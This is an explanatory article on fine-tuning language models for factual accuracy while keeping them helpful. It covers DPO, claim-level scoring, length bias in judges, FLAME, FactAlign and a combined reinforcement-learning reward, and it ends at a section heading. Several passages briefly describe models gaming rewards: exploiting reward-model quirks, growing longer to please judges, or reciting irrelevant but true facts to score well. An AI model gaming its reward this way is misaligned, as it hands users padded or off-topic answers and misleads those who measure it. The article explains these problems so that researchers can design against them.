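# Restricting factuality training to fact-seeking prompts

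## How preference training works and how factual accuracy is scored

Restricting factuality training to fact-seeking prompts is a way of fine-tuning a language model to make fewer false claims while staying useful as a general assistant. A fact-seeking prompt is a request that can be answered well only by stating facts about the world. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a request for a brief history of coffee, which calls for accuracy, with a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, which calls for imagination. Developers add accuracy training only on requests like the one about coffee. They then assess the model by how many of an answer's claims are accurate and how often a judge prefers the answer to a rival model's.

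### Learning from pairs of answers

A newly built language model can only continue text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, set out the classic three steps for turning such a model into an assistant. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate them. SFT is limited because people have to write the good answers, and they often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one.

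So the later steps use preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, one of them marked better. In the older method, developers first train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score, so that its scores agree with the recorded choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a labeller preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

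$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers. Without a constraint, this produces answers that exploit quirks of the reward model, so developers subtract from the score a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move further from the starting model's.

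Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Reward maximisation with a KL penalty has an exact solution: the best model gives each answer its old probability, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Turn that equation round and the reward becomes $\beta$ times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a quantity that training tries to make small:

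$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\log\Big(1+e^{-\beta\,(g(y_w)-g(y_l))}\Big), \qquad g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored set of preference pairs, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of pairs in it, so the loss is an average over pairs.
- $g(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$ (negative if training has lowered it). Multiplied by $\beta$, it takes the place of the reward $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula.
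- $y_w$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$, and $y_l$ the other one.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen starting model gives to it, usually the model that came out of SFT.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull back towards the starting model.

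At the start of training, $g$ is zero for both answers and every pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.693, to the loss. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model learns to double the probability of the preferred answer and halve that of the other. The gap $g(y_w)-g(y_l)$ is then $\log 4$. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives about 0.139, and the loss for that pair falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight in each update. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

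The loss does not depend on why one answer was ranked above the other. Developers can rank two answers by how well they follow the instruction, which gives a helpfulness pair, or by how many of their claims are true, which gives a factuality pair, and they can mix both kinds in one run. The pairs are collected before training starts, whereas in online reinforcement learning the model writes new answers during training and a reward function scores each one.

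### Counting the claims that hold up

Ranking answers by accuracy requires a score, and a long answer usually mixes true and false claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits each answer into atomic facts, which are short claims that each carry one piece of information, and checks each claim against a chosen source. The paper uses Wikipedia. The answer's factual precision is the number of supported claims $S$ divided by the total number of claims $T$. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio and calls $S$ alone the detail level.

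Take two answers to a request for a short biography of Marie Curie:

- "Marie Curie was a physicist born in Warsaw in 1867." This holds three claims (her profession, birthplace and birth year), all true. Precision is 3/3, or 100%.
- "Marie Curie, a physicist born in Warsaw in 1867, discovered polonium and radium, won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911, taught at Oxford and died in London in 1934." This holds ten claims. Oxford and London are wrong, so precision is 8/10, or 80%.

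The short answer has higher precision, though it leaves out nearly everything a reader would want. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refuses often or states fewer facts may score higher. Their average excludes refusals, which helped ChatGPT, since it declined 14.2% of their biography requests. In every model they tested, claims late in an answer were also markedly less accurate than early ones, perhaps because early claims tend to be common knowledge (nationality, profession) and because one error leads to the next. A model that stops sooner should therefore score better. The original tool penalizes answers with fewer than ten facts, but Lin and colleagues turned this penalty off, assuming their helpfulness test would catch answers that said too little.

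One fix is to score coverage as well. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopt a measure called F1@K from SAFE, an earlier tool that checks claims with Google Search. Recall is $S/K$, capped at one, where $K$ is the number of claims expected of a full answer, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If $K$ is 8 in the Curie example, the short answer has recall 3/8 and F1 of about 0.55, while the long one has recall 1 and F1 of about 0.89, so the long answer now ranks higher. The choice of $K$ is a judgment, however. Song and colleagues set it to the median claim count across all the answers they compare, so a model's score can change depending on which other models are in the comparison.

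Human checking is slow and cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so the scoring has to be automated for training. One language model splits the answer into claims, a search step fetches passages, and another model judges whether the passages support each claim. For each model that Min and colleagues checked, the best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the average human score, but they were less reliable on single claims.

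An unsupported claim may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, the annotators found 55% supported and 2.8% contradicted. The search results were inconclusive for the rest, which VeriScore counts as unsupported. A true but obscure claim can therefore lower a model's score as much as an invented one. Amatya and colleagues point out that the common tools also give credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the question.

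### The win rate and its taste for length

Researchers rely on a benchmark called AlpacaEval to measure helpfulness, as described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). The model under test and a baseline model each answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, receives both answers to each instruction and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. A baseline measured against itself gets exactly 50%, so 50% means parity, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 70% into 30%.

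A win rate depends on the baseline model. The public leaderboard uses GPT-4 Turbo as its baseline, while Lin and colleagues use models they trained themselves. The finished FLAME model's 51.2% win rate means it performed about as well as their helpfulness-trained Llama-2 70B, which is far weaker than GPT-4 Turbo.

The judge also gives longer answers higher scores. Dubois and colleagues changed only the length instruction given to the baseline model, which scores 50% by construction. Its score fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. A 41-point swing from one sentence in the prompt is hard to attribute to quality alone, though some of it may be fair, since a longer answer can tell the reader more.

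To correct for length, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three things (which model wrote the answer, how its length compares with the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is for the baseline), then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. The same two prompts now gave 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the score's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where human users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is partial, since length instructions alone could still move one model's length-controlled score between 23% and 29%, according to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024). The documentation for *alpaca eval*, Tatsu Lab's software package for the benchmark, also lists a possible preference for style over factuality among the judge's biases.

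The rewards used in training favor longer answers, as does the evaluation. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary learned rewards on three sets of helpfulness preferences, and answers grew longer on all three. On questions from the WebGPT dataset, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when comparing answers of similar length. The paper then replaced the learned reward, which was trained on thousands of human judgments, with one based only on closeness to a target length, and the results were similar. Against the SFT model, the length reward won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on a dialogue dataset, compared with 58% and 63% for the learned reward. Padding alone does not explain these wins, since picking the longest of eight answers from the SFT model without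 further training won only 48% on WebGPT.

### Why the two goals collide

Longer answers contain more claims, and a model often keeps adding claims beyond what it has reliably learned. Lin and colleagues measured this on Llama-2 70B. After SFT, the model's biographies contained an average of 21.1 correct claims and 26.8 false ones. DPO on helpfulness pairs raised those averages to 24.6 and 35.0, so about seven in ten of the net added claims were false. On AlpacaEval, the judge still preferred the DPO model to the SFT model in 72.9% of comparisons, and the DPO model's answers were about 64% longer.

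The damage shows more reliably in the number of false claims than in their share. On the fact-seeking subset of AlpacaEval, false claims per answer rose from 29.0 to 34.6, but correct claims also rose, and precision improved slightly, from 38.6% to 41.6%. Biographies are a harsh test because many of the subjects are obscure. On both tests, a user who reads the whole answer encounters more false claims.

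Training only for accuracy reduces false claims but improves helpfulness less than training for helpfulness does. When Lin and colleagues ran DPO on factuality pairs alone, false claims per biography fell to 23.9, but the model won only 40.8% of comparisons with the helpfulness-trained one. It was still more helpful than the SFT model they both started from, which won 27.1% against the same opponent.

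Accuracy scores make least sense for requests like the pig story. Song and colleagues counted the verifiable claims in GPT-4's answers and found about two per sentence in biographies but only 0.03 per sentence in creative stories, or about one claim in a 34-sentence story. Ranking a preference pair on so few claims is close to random. Worse, tools such as FActScore and SAFE extract every statement, whether or not anyone could check it, so they would count the pig's arrival on the moon as an error. DPO on such pairs would teach the model to invent as little as possible in its stories.

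### Factuality pairs alone, in two narrow domains

Researchers used DPO to reduce false claims before anyone tried to protect general helpfulness. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to write short biographies of 355 well-known people and to answer six questions about each of 200 common medical conditions. They held out 59 people and 50 conditions for testing. For each training prompt, they sampled ten answers per biography or six per medical question and scored each answer for truthfulness. They paired every answer with every other answer to the same prompt and marked the higher-scoring one as better, dropping ties and using no human labels. Ten answers give 45 pairs, so the 296 training biographies yield up to 13,320 pairs.

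The experiments used two scores. One was FActScore, with Wikipedia as the source. The other needed no source. Each claim was turned into a question, the base model answered it 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed was used as a measure of confidence. Each trained model was then tested on the held-out people and conditions. The table gives the results for Llama-2, with average claims per answer. The chat model is Meta's release, which had already gone through ordinary preference training.

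| Llama-2 7B model | Biographies, correct / wrong | Precision | Medical, correct / wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.19 / 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 / 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Chat model | 19.03 / 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 / 5.50 | 63.6% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore | 17.06 / 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 / 3.47 | 78.3% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by confidence | 11.31 / 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 / 4.80 | 70.4% |

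The FActScore version's error rate was 58% lower than the chat model's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. It also made more correct claims on both tasks than the SFT model it started from, so it did not gain accuracy just by saying less. The confidence version gained accuracy but lost some detail. Because the model was trained and tested on the same score, it might have learned only to raise that score, so Tian and colleagues also paid people to check answers from the Llama-1 models. They rated biography accuracy at 58.2% before DPO and 84.6% after, and medical accuracy at 66.2% before and 83.8% after.

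Tian and colleagues did not target general helpfulness, and every training and test prompt asked for facts. Their evaluation checked whether medical claims were relevant to the question, but it did not cover stories, advice or coding, or measure a win rate on varied instructions. The tuned model's answers became somewhat terser, and GPT-4 rated it as less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 questions. When they applied the same training to the finished chat model, biography precision rose from 74.8% to 83.1%, and medical precision from 63.6% to 68.2%, a much smaller gain than from the SFT model. They left open how best to combine ordinary preference rewards with factuality rankings. Lin and colleagues objected that the method overlooked instruction following, and sorted the prompts before training on them.

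## Sorting prompts and training each kind on its own data

When Lin and colleagues tried to make a model more accurate by training it on more accurate biographies, it became less accurate. They concluded that a model should learn to answer fact-seeking prompts from its own writing, but can still learn from human-written answers to other prompts. Their recipe, FLAME, therefore begins by sorting prompts into these two kinds.

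### The pilot study on biographies

The experiment used the pretrained Llama-2 7B, with 500 people as training subjects and another 183 for testing. They varied in nationality, profession and fame. Sample biographies of five training subjects showed the model the format. For each of the other 495, the model wrote ten biographies from memory, then ten more after a search tool added ten Wikipedia passages to the prompt.

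Lin and colleagues then trained four models on these biographies, and all four had to answer from memory. The table gives the averages on the test subjects.

| Llama-2 7B model | Correct / wrong claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | 14.4 / 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Pretrained, with Wikipedia passages | 18.6 / 15.9 | 55.4% |
| SFT on answers from memory | 13.4 / 21.8 | 37.9% |
| SFT on assisted answers | 13.5 / 23.7 | 35.7% |
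| DPO, own answers ranked by FActScore | 15.4 / 20.7 | 41.6% |
| DPO, assisted answers preferred to unassisted ones | 12.7 / 34.9 | 23.5% |

The assisted biographies were far more accurate than the unassisted ones, yet models trained on them did worse. With DPO, preferring assisted answers left the model with only 23.5% precision, while ranking the model's own ten answers against each other, as Tian and colleagues had done, raised it to 41.6%.

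Lin and colleagues think the likely cause is unfamiliar information. Suppose an assisted biography of an obscure actress gives her correct birth year, which the model never learned. Training rewards the model for producing a year it has no basis for, so it learns to state a birth year whether or not it knows one. The claim counts fit this account. Adding DPO after SFT on assisted answers led the model to make 11 more wrong claims per biography, and slightly fewer correct ones, than SFT alone.

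The result of the DPO run has another possible explanation. Every preferred answer came from one process and every rejected answer from another, so the model could have learned to tell them apart by tone or layout and learned little about truth. Answers sampled from one model in one way have fewer such differences. Both explanations are reasons to rank a model's own answers against each other.

Some of the pilot's results are more reliable than others. The gap between the two SFT models is 2.2 points on 183 people, with no error bars, and might be noise. The gap between the two DPO models is 18 points, which is unlikely to be chance. However, the successful method made only a modest gain of 3.7 points over SFT and 2.5 over the pretrained model. Tian and colleagues gained 19 points on biographies with nearly the same procedure, but they chose well-known people, whereas the pilot included obscure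 ones. Ranking cannot help much when all ten answers about a person are mostly wrong.

The pilot doesn't test sorting either, because every prompt in it asked for a biography, so the case for sorting rests on argument. Human answers are good for teaching a model to do what the user asked. On fact-seeking prompts, though, they also contain facts the model may not know, and the pilot suggests that training on such answers does harm. A person's story about a pig who goes to the moon poses little of this risk, because it has few facts to get wrong. A developer who knows which prompts seek facts can therefore keep the benefit of human answers and avoid most of the harm. Sorting also lets the developer avoid running the claim checker on stories.

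### Supervised fine-tuning from two sources

Lin and colleagues applied their full method to Llama-2 70B, using prompts of every kind. They began with an ordinary SFT model trained on 3,200 prompts, each paired with its top-ranked human answer, from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. Another 1,630 examples taught the model to grade answers on a five-point scale so that it could later judge its own. This setup comes from earlier work on "self-rewarding" language models and doesn't require a stronger model or new human ratings.

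The researchers then had the ordinary SFT model sort the 3,200 prompts by asking it whether answering each one required "the factual knowledge from Wikipedia". It answered yes for 1,013 prompts (32%) and no for the other 2,187. It classified requests for information about the Commodore 64 computer and for an account of the American Revolution as needing this knowledge, but not a request for a dinner-table story containing a zombie and an ethernet cable, or a question about whether the internet's focus on engagement causes most of its problems. Because the sorting question refers to Wikipedia, which is also the accuracy checker's source, the model could misclassify fact-seeking prompts whose answers lie elsewhere.

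The 2,187 other prompts kept their human answers. For the 1,013 fact-seeking prompts, the pretrained model wrote new answers. The researchers used a search tool to find the five most similar prompts in the collection and placed them, with their human answers, before each new prompt as examples. In the paper's illustration, a request for a brief history of coffee follows requests for an outline of Turkish history and a brief history of Duke basketball. The model then wrote ten answers to the coffee prompt, and all ten became training targets.

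People supply the form of a good answer through the five examples, and the pretrained model supplies the facts. Nobody checks the ten answers for accuracy at this stage, so the model's existing mistakes go into the training data along with correct facts. The aim is only to avoid training the model to assert things it did not learn in pretraining. Lin and colleagues then trained a second SFT model from the pretrained one, using the mixture of human-written and self-written answers.

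### A helpfulness score and a factuality score

DPO needs many more prompts than the original collection holds, so the chat version of Llama-2 70B wrote about 20,000 new ones. The second SFT model answered each prompt four times and graded its own answers for helpfulness. The grading instructions award up to five points:

- one if the answer is relevant
- one if it covers a substantial part of the question
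- one if it answers the basic elements usefully
- one if it is comprehensive, well organized and written as an assistant would write it
- one if it is expertly tailored to the question, with nothing extraneous

No point depends directly on whether the claims are true, and at least two reward coverage. The model graded each answer three times, and the average was the helpfulness score. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a helpfulness pair, unless their scores were equal. This step was applied to both fact-seeking and other prompts.

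Answers to fact-seeking prompts also received a factuality score, equal to their factual precision. One 7-billion-parameter model split each answer into claims, and another checked the claims against ten Wikipedia passages. The search tool used the user's prompt as its query, not the individual claims, so every claim in an answer was checked against the same ten passages. Those passages may not support a true claim about a side topic.

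Lin and colleagues tested this checker on answers whose errors people had already marked. They ranked the answers by number of errors, once using the checker's count and once using the human count, and the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.34. Leaving ties aside, the checker and the human annotators put two randomly chosen answers in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was the best version they tried. Judging whole sentences instead of single claims gave 0.25, and using the 70-billion-parameter SFT model as the judge gave 0.31. The factuality signal is therefore noisy, although taking the best and worst of four answers should help, because they are easier to order than a random pair.

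The researchers formed the factuality pair from the answers with the highest and lowest factuality scores, but discarded it if the two answers' helpfulness scores differed by more than 0.5. Each helpfulness score is the average of three whole-number grades, so the scores in a kept pair differed by at most one third.

The condition keeps the factuality pairs from teaching the model to be unhelpful. Otherwise, the most accurate of four answers could be a single safe sentence, and DPO would push the model towards answers like that. Because the condition makes the two answers in a pair about equally helpful, the model mostly learns which one is more accurate.

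The condition also discards many pairs. A run that started from the ordinary SFT model yielded 18,454 helpfulness pairs and 3,315 factuality pairs. In a side experiment on the same setup, Lin and colleagues dropped the condition, ranked the answers by a weighted sum of the two scores, and got 6,340 pairs. If that method gives about one pair per fact-seeking prompt, as its description suggests, the condition removed nearly half of the possible factuality pairs. The full recipe, which started from the second SFT model, yielded 18,603 helpfulness pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs.

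### An example with four answers

Suppose the prompt is the request for a brief history of coffee, and the model writes these four (invented) answers.

| Answer | Three gradings | Helpfulness score | Claims judged true | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long and well organized, some wrong dates | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| B: long and lively, half of it made up | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | 9 of 18 | 50% |
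| C: medium length, mostly right | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| D: short and careful | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The helpfulness pair is A over D, the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. The factuality pair is D over B, and it is kept because the helpfulness scores of D and B differ by 0.33. Answer D is rejected in one pair and preferred in the other, and C appears in neither.

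These two pairs push D in opposite directions. At the start of training, the gap $g(y_w)-g(y_l)$ is zero for every pair, so the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the gap is $-\beta/2$ and the loss pushes equally hard on every pair. If the model saw each pair equally often, the two pushes on D would cancel, leaving a push up on A, the most helpful answer, and a push down on B, the least accurate. That would be a sensible result for these four answers.

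But Lin and colleagues drew half of the training examples from the helpfulness pairs and half from the factuality pairs, although the helpfulness set was more than four times as large. In the full recipe, the model therefore sees each factuality pair, on average, about 4.4 times as often as each helpfulness pair. The net push on D is upwards, and the model learns to favour the short, careful answer on this prompt.

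Suppose one of the three gradings of D comes out as 3 instead of 4. Its helpfulness score falls to 3.67, and the gap to B grows to 0.67. The factuality pair is dropped, but the pair preferring A over D stays. This one-point change reverses the effect of training on D, the model's most accurate answer, which is now pushed down with nothing to offset it. Training also no longer penalizes B for making up half its claims.

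So the 0.5 condition favours helpfulness where it conflicts most sharply with accuracy, based on a fairly noisy grade. This is defensible if the aim is to gain accuracy wherever doing so reduces helpfulness only slightly. It also means that the sorting step only determines which prompts are eligible for accuracy training.

Drawing evenly from the factuality and helpfulness pairs matters as much. It made factuality pairs 50% of the training examples, compared with 18% if the researchers had pooled all the pairs. The DPO run lasted 500 steps of 64 examples each, so the model trained on each factuality pair nearly four times on average but did not get through all the helpfulness pairs once. The proportion sets the balance between the two goals, and the paper gives no results for other proportions.

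The finished model reached 47.9% precision on biographies, compared with 42.3% after ordinary SFT and DPO, with no measured loss of helpfulness. Lin and colleagues claim only that the model agrees more closely with Wikipedia. They balanced just two skills, and they say it is uncertain whether a trade-off between them would appear in larger-scale alignment.

### FactAlign, which has no classifier

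A developer could write fact-seeking prompts instead of sorting existing ones. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) takes this approach. For each of 38 topics, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 30 questions about specific and fairly obscure things, such as a person, place or company, which makes 1,140 prompts per round. The model in training answered them, and an automatic checker using GPT-3.5 and Wikipedia labelled each claim. The researchers mixed these data with UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data covering many kinds of prompt. As in FLAME, only fact-seeking prompts get accuracy labels.

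The training method also differs. DPO needs two answers to compare, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label, good or bad, on a single answer. With $g(y)$ as in the DPO loss, the loss for one answer is

$$\ell(y)=\lambda\Big(1-\sigma\big(\pm\beta\,(g(y)-z_0)\big)\Big)$$

with a plus sign for good answers and a minus sign for bad ones. Here $\lambda$ is a weight and $z_0$ is the average distance (the KL divergence) between the model in training and its starting point. Training lowers the loss by raising good answers above that average drift and pushing bad ones below it.

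Since KTO does not need pairs, it can train on parts of an answer. Huang and Chen treat each sentence as an answer to a prompt containing the original question and all the sentences before it. A sentence counts as good only if the checker supports every claim in it. Suppose the answer is a short biography: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911. She died in London in 1934." The loss raises the probability of the first two sentences and lowers that of the third, which is false. A single label for the whole answer would treat all three alike. The total loss is the whole-answer loss plus twice the sentence loss.

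An answer to a fact-seeking prompt is labeled good as a whole if its F1@100, which is F1@K with $K$ set to 100, is above 0.75. An answer with perfect precision needs more than 60 supported claims to pass, so a 40-claim biography with no unsupported claims would be labeled bad. An answer with 80% precision needs about 71 supported claims out of 88. FLAME scores accuracy and helpfulness separately on these prompts, whereas here the recall part of F1 serves as a proxy for helpfulness.

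Huang and Chen ran three rounds and sampled new answers from the improved model each time. They tested the models on LongFact, a set of questions on the same 38 topics, excluding the training prompts, and asked for as much detail as possible. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 grades answers in multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

| Model, before → after FactAlign | F1@100 | Precision | Claims per answer | MT-Bench |
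|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 66.8 → 135.1 | 4.41 → 5.70 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 81.5 → 106.7 | 6.58 → 6.63 |
| Llama-3 8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 121.5 → 132.6 | 7.38 → 7.44 |

Gemma's large rise in F1 comes almost entirely from longer answers, as Huang and Chen acknowledge. Precision rose by two points while the number of claims doubled, so unsupported claims per answer rose from roughly 15 to 28. Llama-3 8B, which already wrote long answers, improved more clearly, with unsupported claims falling from about 34 to 29. Helpfulness barely improved on the two models that their makers had already aligned. Gemma had only been through SFT, and much of its improvement on MT-Bench may come from the general preference data.

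Huang and Chen's ablation, in which they removed one ingredient at a time, is more directly relevant to mixing. Each run used one round of training on Gemma.

| Gemma 2B, one round | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (SFT only) | 61.7 | 77.4% |
| Full method | 77.1 | 78.4% |
| Without the sentence loss | 73.1 | 73.3% |
| Without the factuality data | 68.9 | 69.9% |
| Without the general data | 61.3 | 65.7% |

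General preference data alone made answers longer and less precise, much as helpfulness training did to Llama-2. Surprisingly, training on factuality data alone (last row) cut precision by almost 12 points from the starting model, on the kind of question it was supposed to improve. Huang and Chen found that without general data the model easily overfitted and often produced repetitive text. Tian and colleagues had trained on factuality pairs alone without these problems, but with a different loss and a larger model. The finding may therefore apply mainly to small models trained on about a thousand similar prompts. Still, general data seem to do more than protect helpfulness here, since factuality training itself failed without them. Amatya and colleagues left out the general data when they retrained FactAlign, which affects how to interpret their result.

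The sentence loss also occasionally made training unstable. Huang and Chen suspect this happened because the factuality examples were too sparse among the general ones. FLAME addresses this imbalance by drawing half of its training examples from the smaller set.

Constructing factuality prompts avoids a classifier's mistakes but limits the range of prompts. All the factuality prompts in FactAlign are general questions about a specific thing, which Huang and Chen list as a limitation. When they trained on only half the topics, F1@100 on the held-out topics was 72.2, compared with 68.2 for general data alone. On the topics seen in training, it was 76.5 compared with 69.5, so the gain was over 40% smaller on the held-out topics. FactAlign shows that mixing constructed prompts with general data works, but it doesn't show whether sorting would work better, because it doesn't compare the constructed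 prompts with ones that a classifier picked out of ordinary user requests.

### Published accounts from developers

*Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) describes a newer method in which the grader sorts the prompts. The grader is a language model that scores answers for hallucination during fine-tuning, and it first classifies each query as factual or open-ended. For a factual query, it extracts from a reference answer the definition, relationship, equation or set of facts that a correct answer must contain, and applies strict rules. For an open-ended query, it scores relevance, coherence and faithfulness to the instruction, without comparing the answer to the reference. The stated reason, which is close to Lin and colleagues', is that a strict check would penalize harmless or creative answers. Unlike FLAME, the method needs a reference answer for every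 factual query.

Companies that train large assistants describe divisions that only partly match this one. Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), reports training a model by reinforcement learning on many families of tasks. In one family, a judge model looks for sentences that make a factual claim without evidence in the context (the documents, tool results or other text the model has been given), and its verdicts serve as a reward. This restricts one kind of factual grading to some tasks, but it measures agreement with the supplied text, so a claim that matches a mistaken document would pass.

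For general prompts, including creative writing and open-ended questions, Moonshot's model compares pairs of its own answers against written criteria. The developers list factuality among the values this is meant to instil, along with helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning and safety. They don't describe sorting these prompts by whether they call for facts. In effect, how much accuracy counts in a story depends on the criteria and on the model's judgment in each case.

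Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026) treats factuality more uniformly. It groups factual errors and hallucinations with failures to follow instructions, logical inconsistencies and clumsy language, under the heading "foundational correctness". It calls this correctness a prerequisite for all later optimization, because an answer with factual errors can mislead the user however polished it is. It also states that task domains such as writing, question answering, role-playing and translation need distinct reward signals, which come from a combination of fixed rules and two kinds of learned grader. It does not say that any factuality grader runs only on some prompts. The description could fit a system that checks facts everywhere and relies on the grader to recognize fiction, or one that turns the check off for role-playing.

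## Scoring accuracy and helpfulness together in one reward

Sorting determines which prompts get accuracy training, but not how much accuracy should count on those prompts relative to the other things a reader wants. FLAME handles this with two kinds of preference pair, and in the coffee example one kind rewarded the short, careful answer while the other penalized it. A developer can instead give each answer a single score that combines accuracy, detail and relevance.

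The case for a combined score is strongest in online reinforcement learning. A stored set of preference pairs contains only the bad answers someone happened to collect, but in online training the model will drift towards any short or off-topic answers that score well. The score therefore has to penalize every easy way of looking accurate without being helpful.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) at Meta designed a score of this kind for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. On six tests of long factual answers, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision 10 points lower than its non-reasoning counterpart, and QwQ-32B was 13 points lower than its counterpart. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because developers train reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code.

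### The reward, term by term

Rewarding precision alone can encourage short answers, as the two Curie biographies showed. If detail is rewarded too, a model may give irrelevant answers, since it could score highly on both by reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. The researchers saw a milder case in early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

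Their reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a term for each of these problems:

$$R(y\mid x)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\,\log(1+F)+\mu\cdot\mathbb{1}[\,y\succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

- $F$ is the number of claims that VeriScore finds supported, and $T$ is the total number of claims.
- $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights that the developer chooses.
- $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's own answer to the same prompt.
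- The last factor is 1 if a judge model prefers $y$ to $y_{\text{ref}}$, and 0 otherwise.

An answer that breaks the required format gets −1 instead.

The first term, factual precision with one added to the denominator, discourages false claims. The added one avoids division by zero when an answer makes no claims. It also penalizes very short answers. Even when every claim is true, answers with one, three and fifty claims score 0.5, 0.75 and 0.98.

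The second term discourages brevity. Because of the logarithm, the first ten supported claims add about 2.4 to $\log(1+F)$, while going from 40 to 50 claims adds only 0.2. The third term discourages irrelevance. The judge is the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes its own answer and then picks the better of the two. The bonus is therefore a direct check on whether training has made the model less helpful.

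For each prompt, the model writes four answers, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average of the four. Answers above the average become more likely, and answers below it become less likely. Suppose the four invented coffee answers form one such group, and the judge prefers A and C to the starting model's answer, but not B or D. The published model was trained with $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$.

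| Answer | Supported claims | $F/(T+1)$ | Bonus | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, some wrong dates | 15 of 20 | 0.714 | 0.1 | 0.814 | +0.075 |
| B: long, half made up | 9 of 18 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.474 | −0.265 |
| C: medium length, mostly right | 12 of 15 | 0.750 | 0.1 | 0.850 | +0.111 |
| D: short and careful | 9 of 10 | 0.818 | 0 | 0.818 | +0.079 |

The short accurate answer, D, and the long mixed one, A, score almost the same because the bonus is worth about ten points of precision. Training reinforces C the most, which FLAME's pairs left out. Even if the judge also gave B the bonus, B would score only 0.574, still the lowest of the four.

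The weights also determine when adding an uncertain claim raises the expected reward. For answer D, one more claim raises the expected first term only if it has more than an 82% chance of being supported. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 73%. Raising $\lambda$ therefore encourages the model to include less certain claims.

The bonus is too small to stop the worst cases by itself. If the answer about immigration law had 40 supported claims out of 41, its first term would be 0.95. An answer that tried to describe Wildes's life and had six supported claims out of ten would get 0.55, or 0.65 with the bonus, and would lose by a wide margin. The bonus can still work on average if most answers in a group stay on topic and have similar precision, since it then determines which of them gets the higher reward.

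### Results on six sets of factual questions

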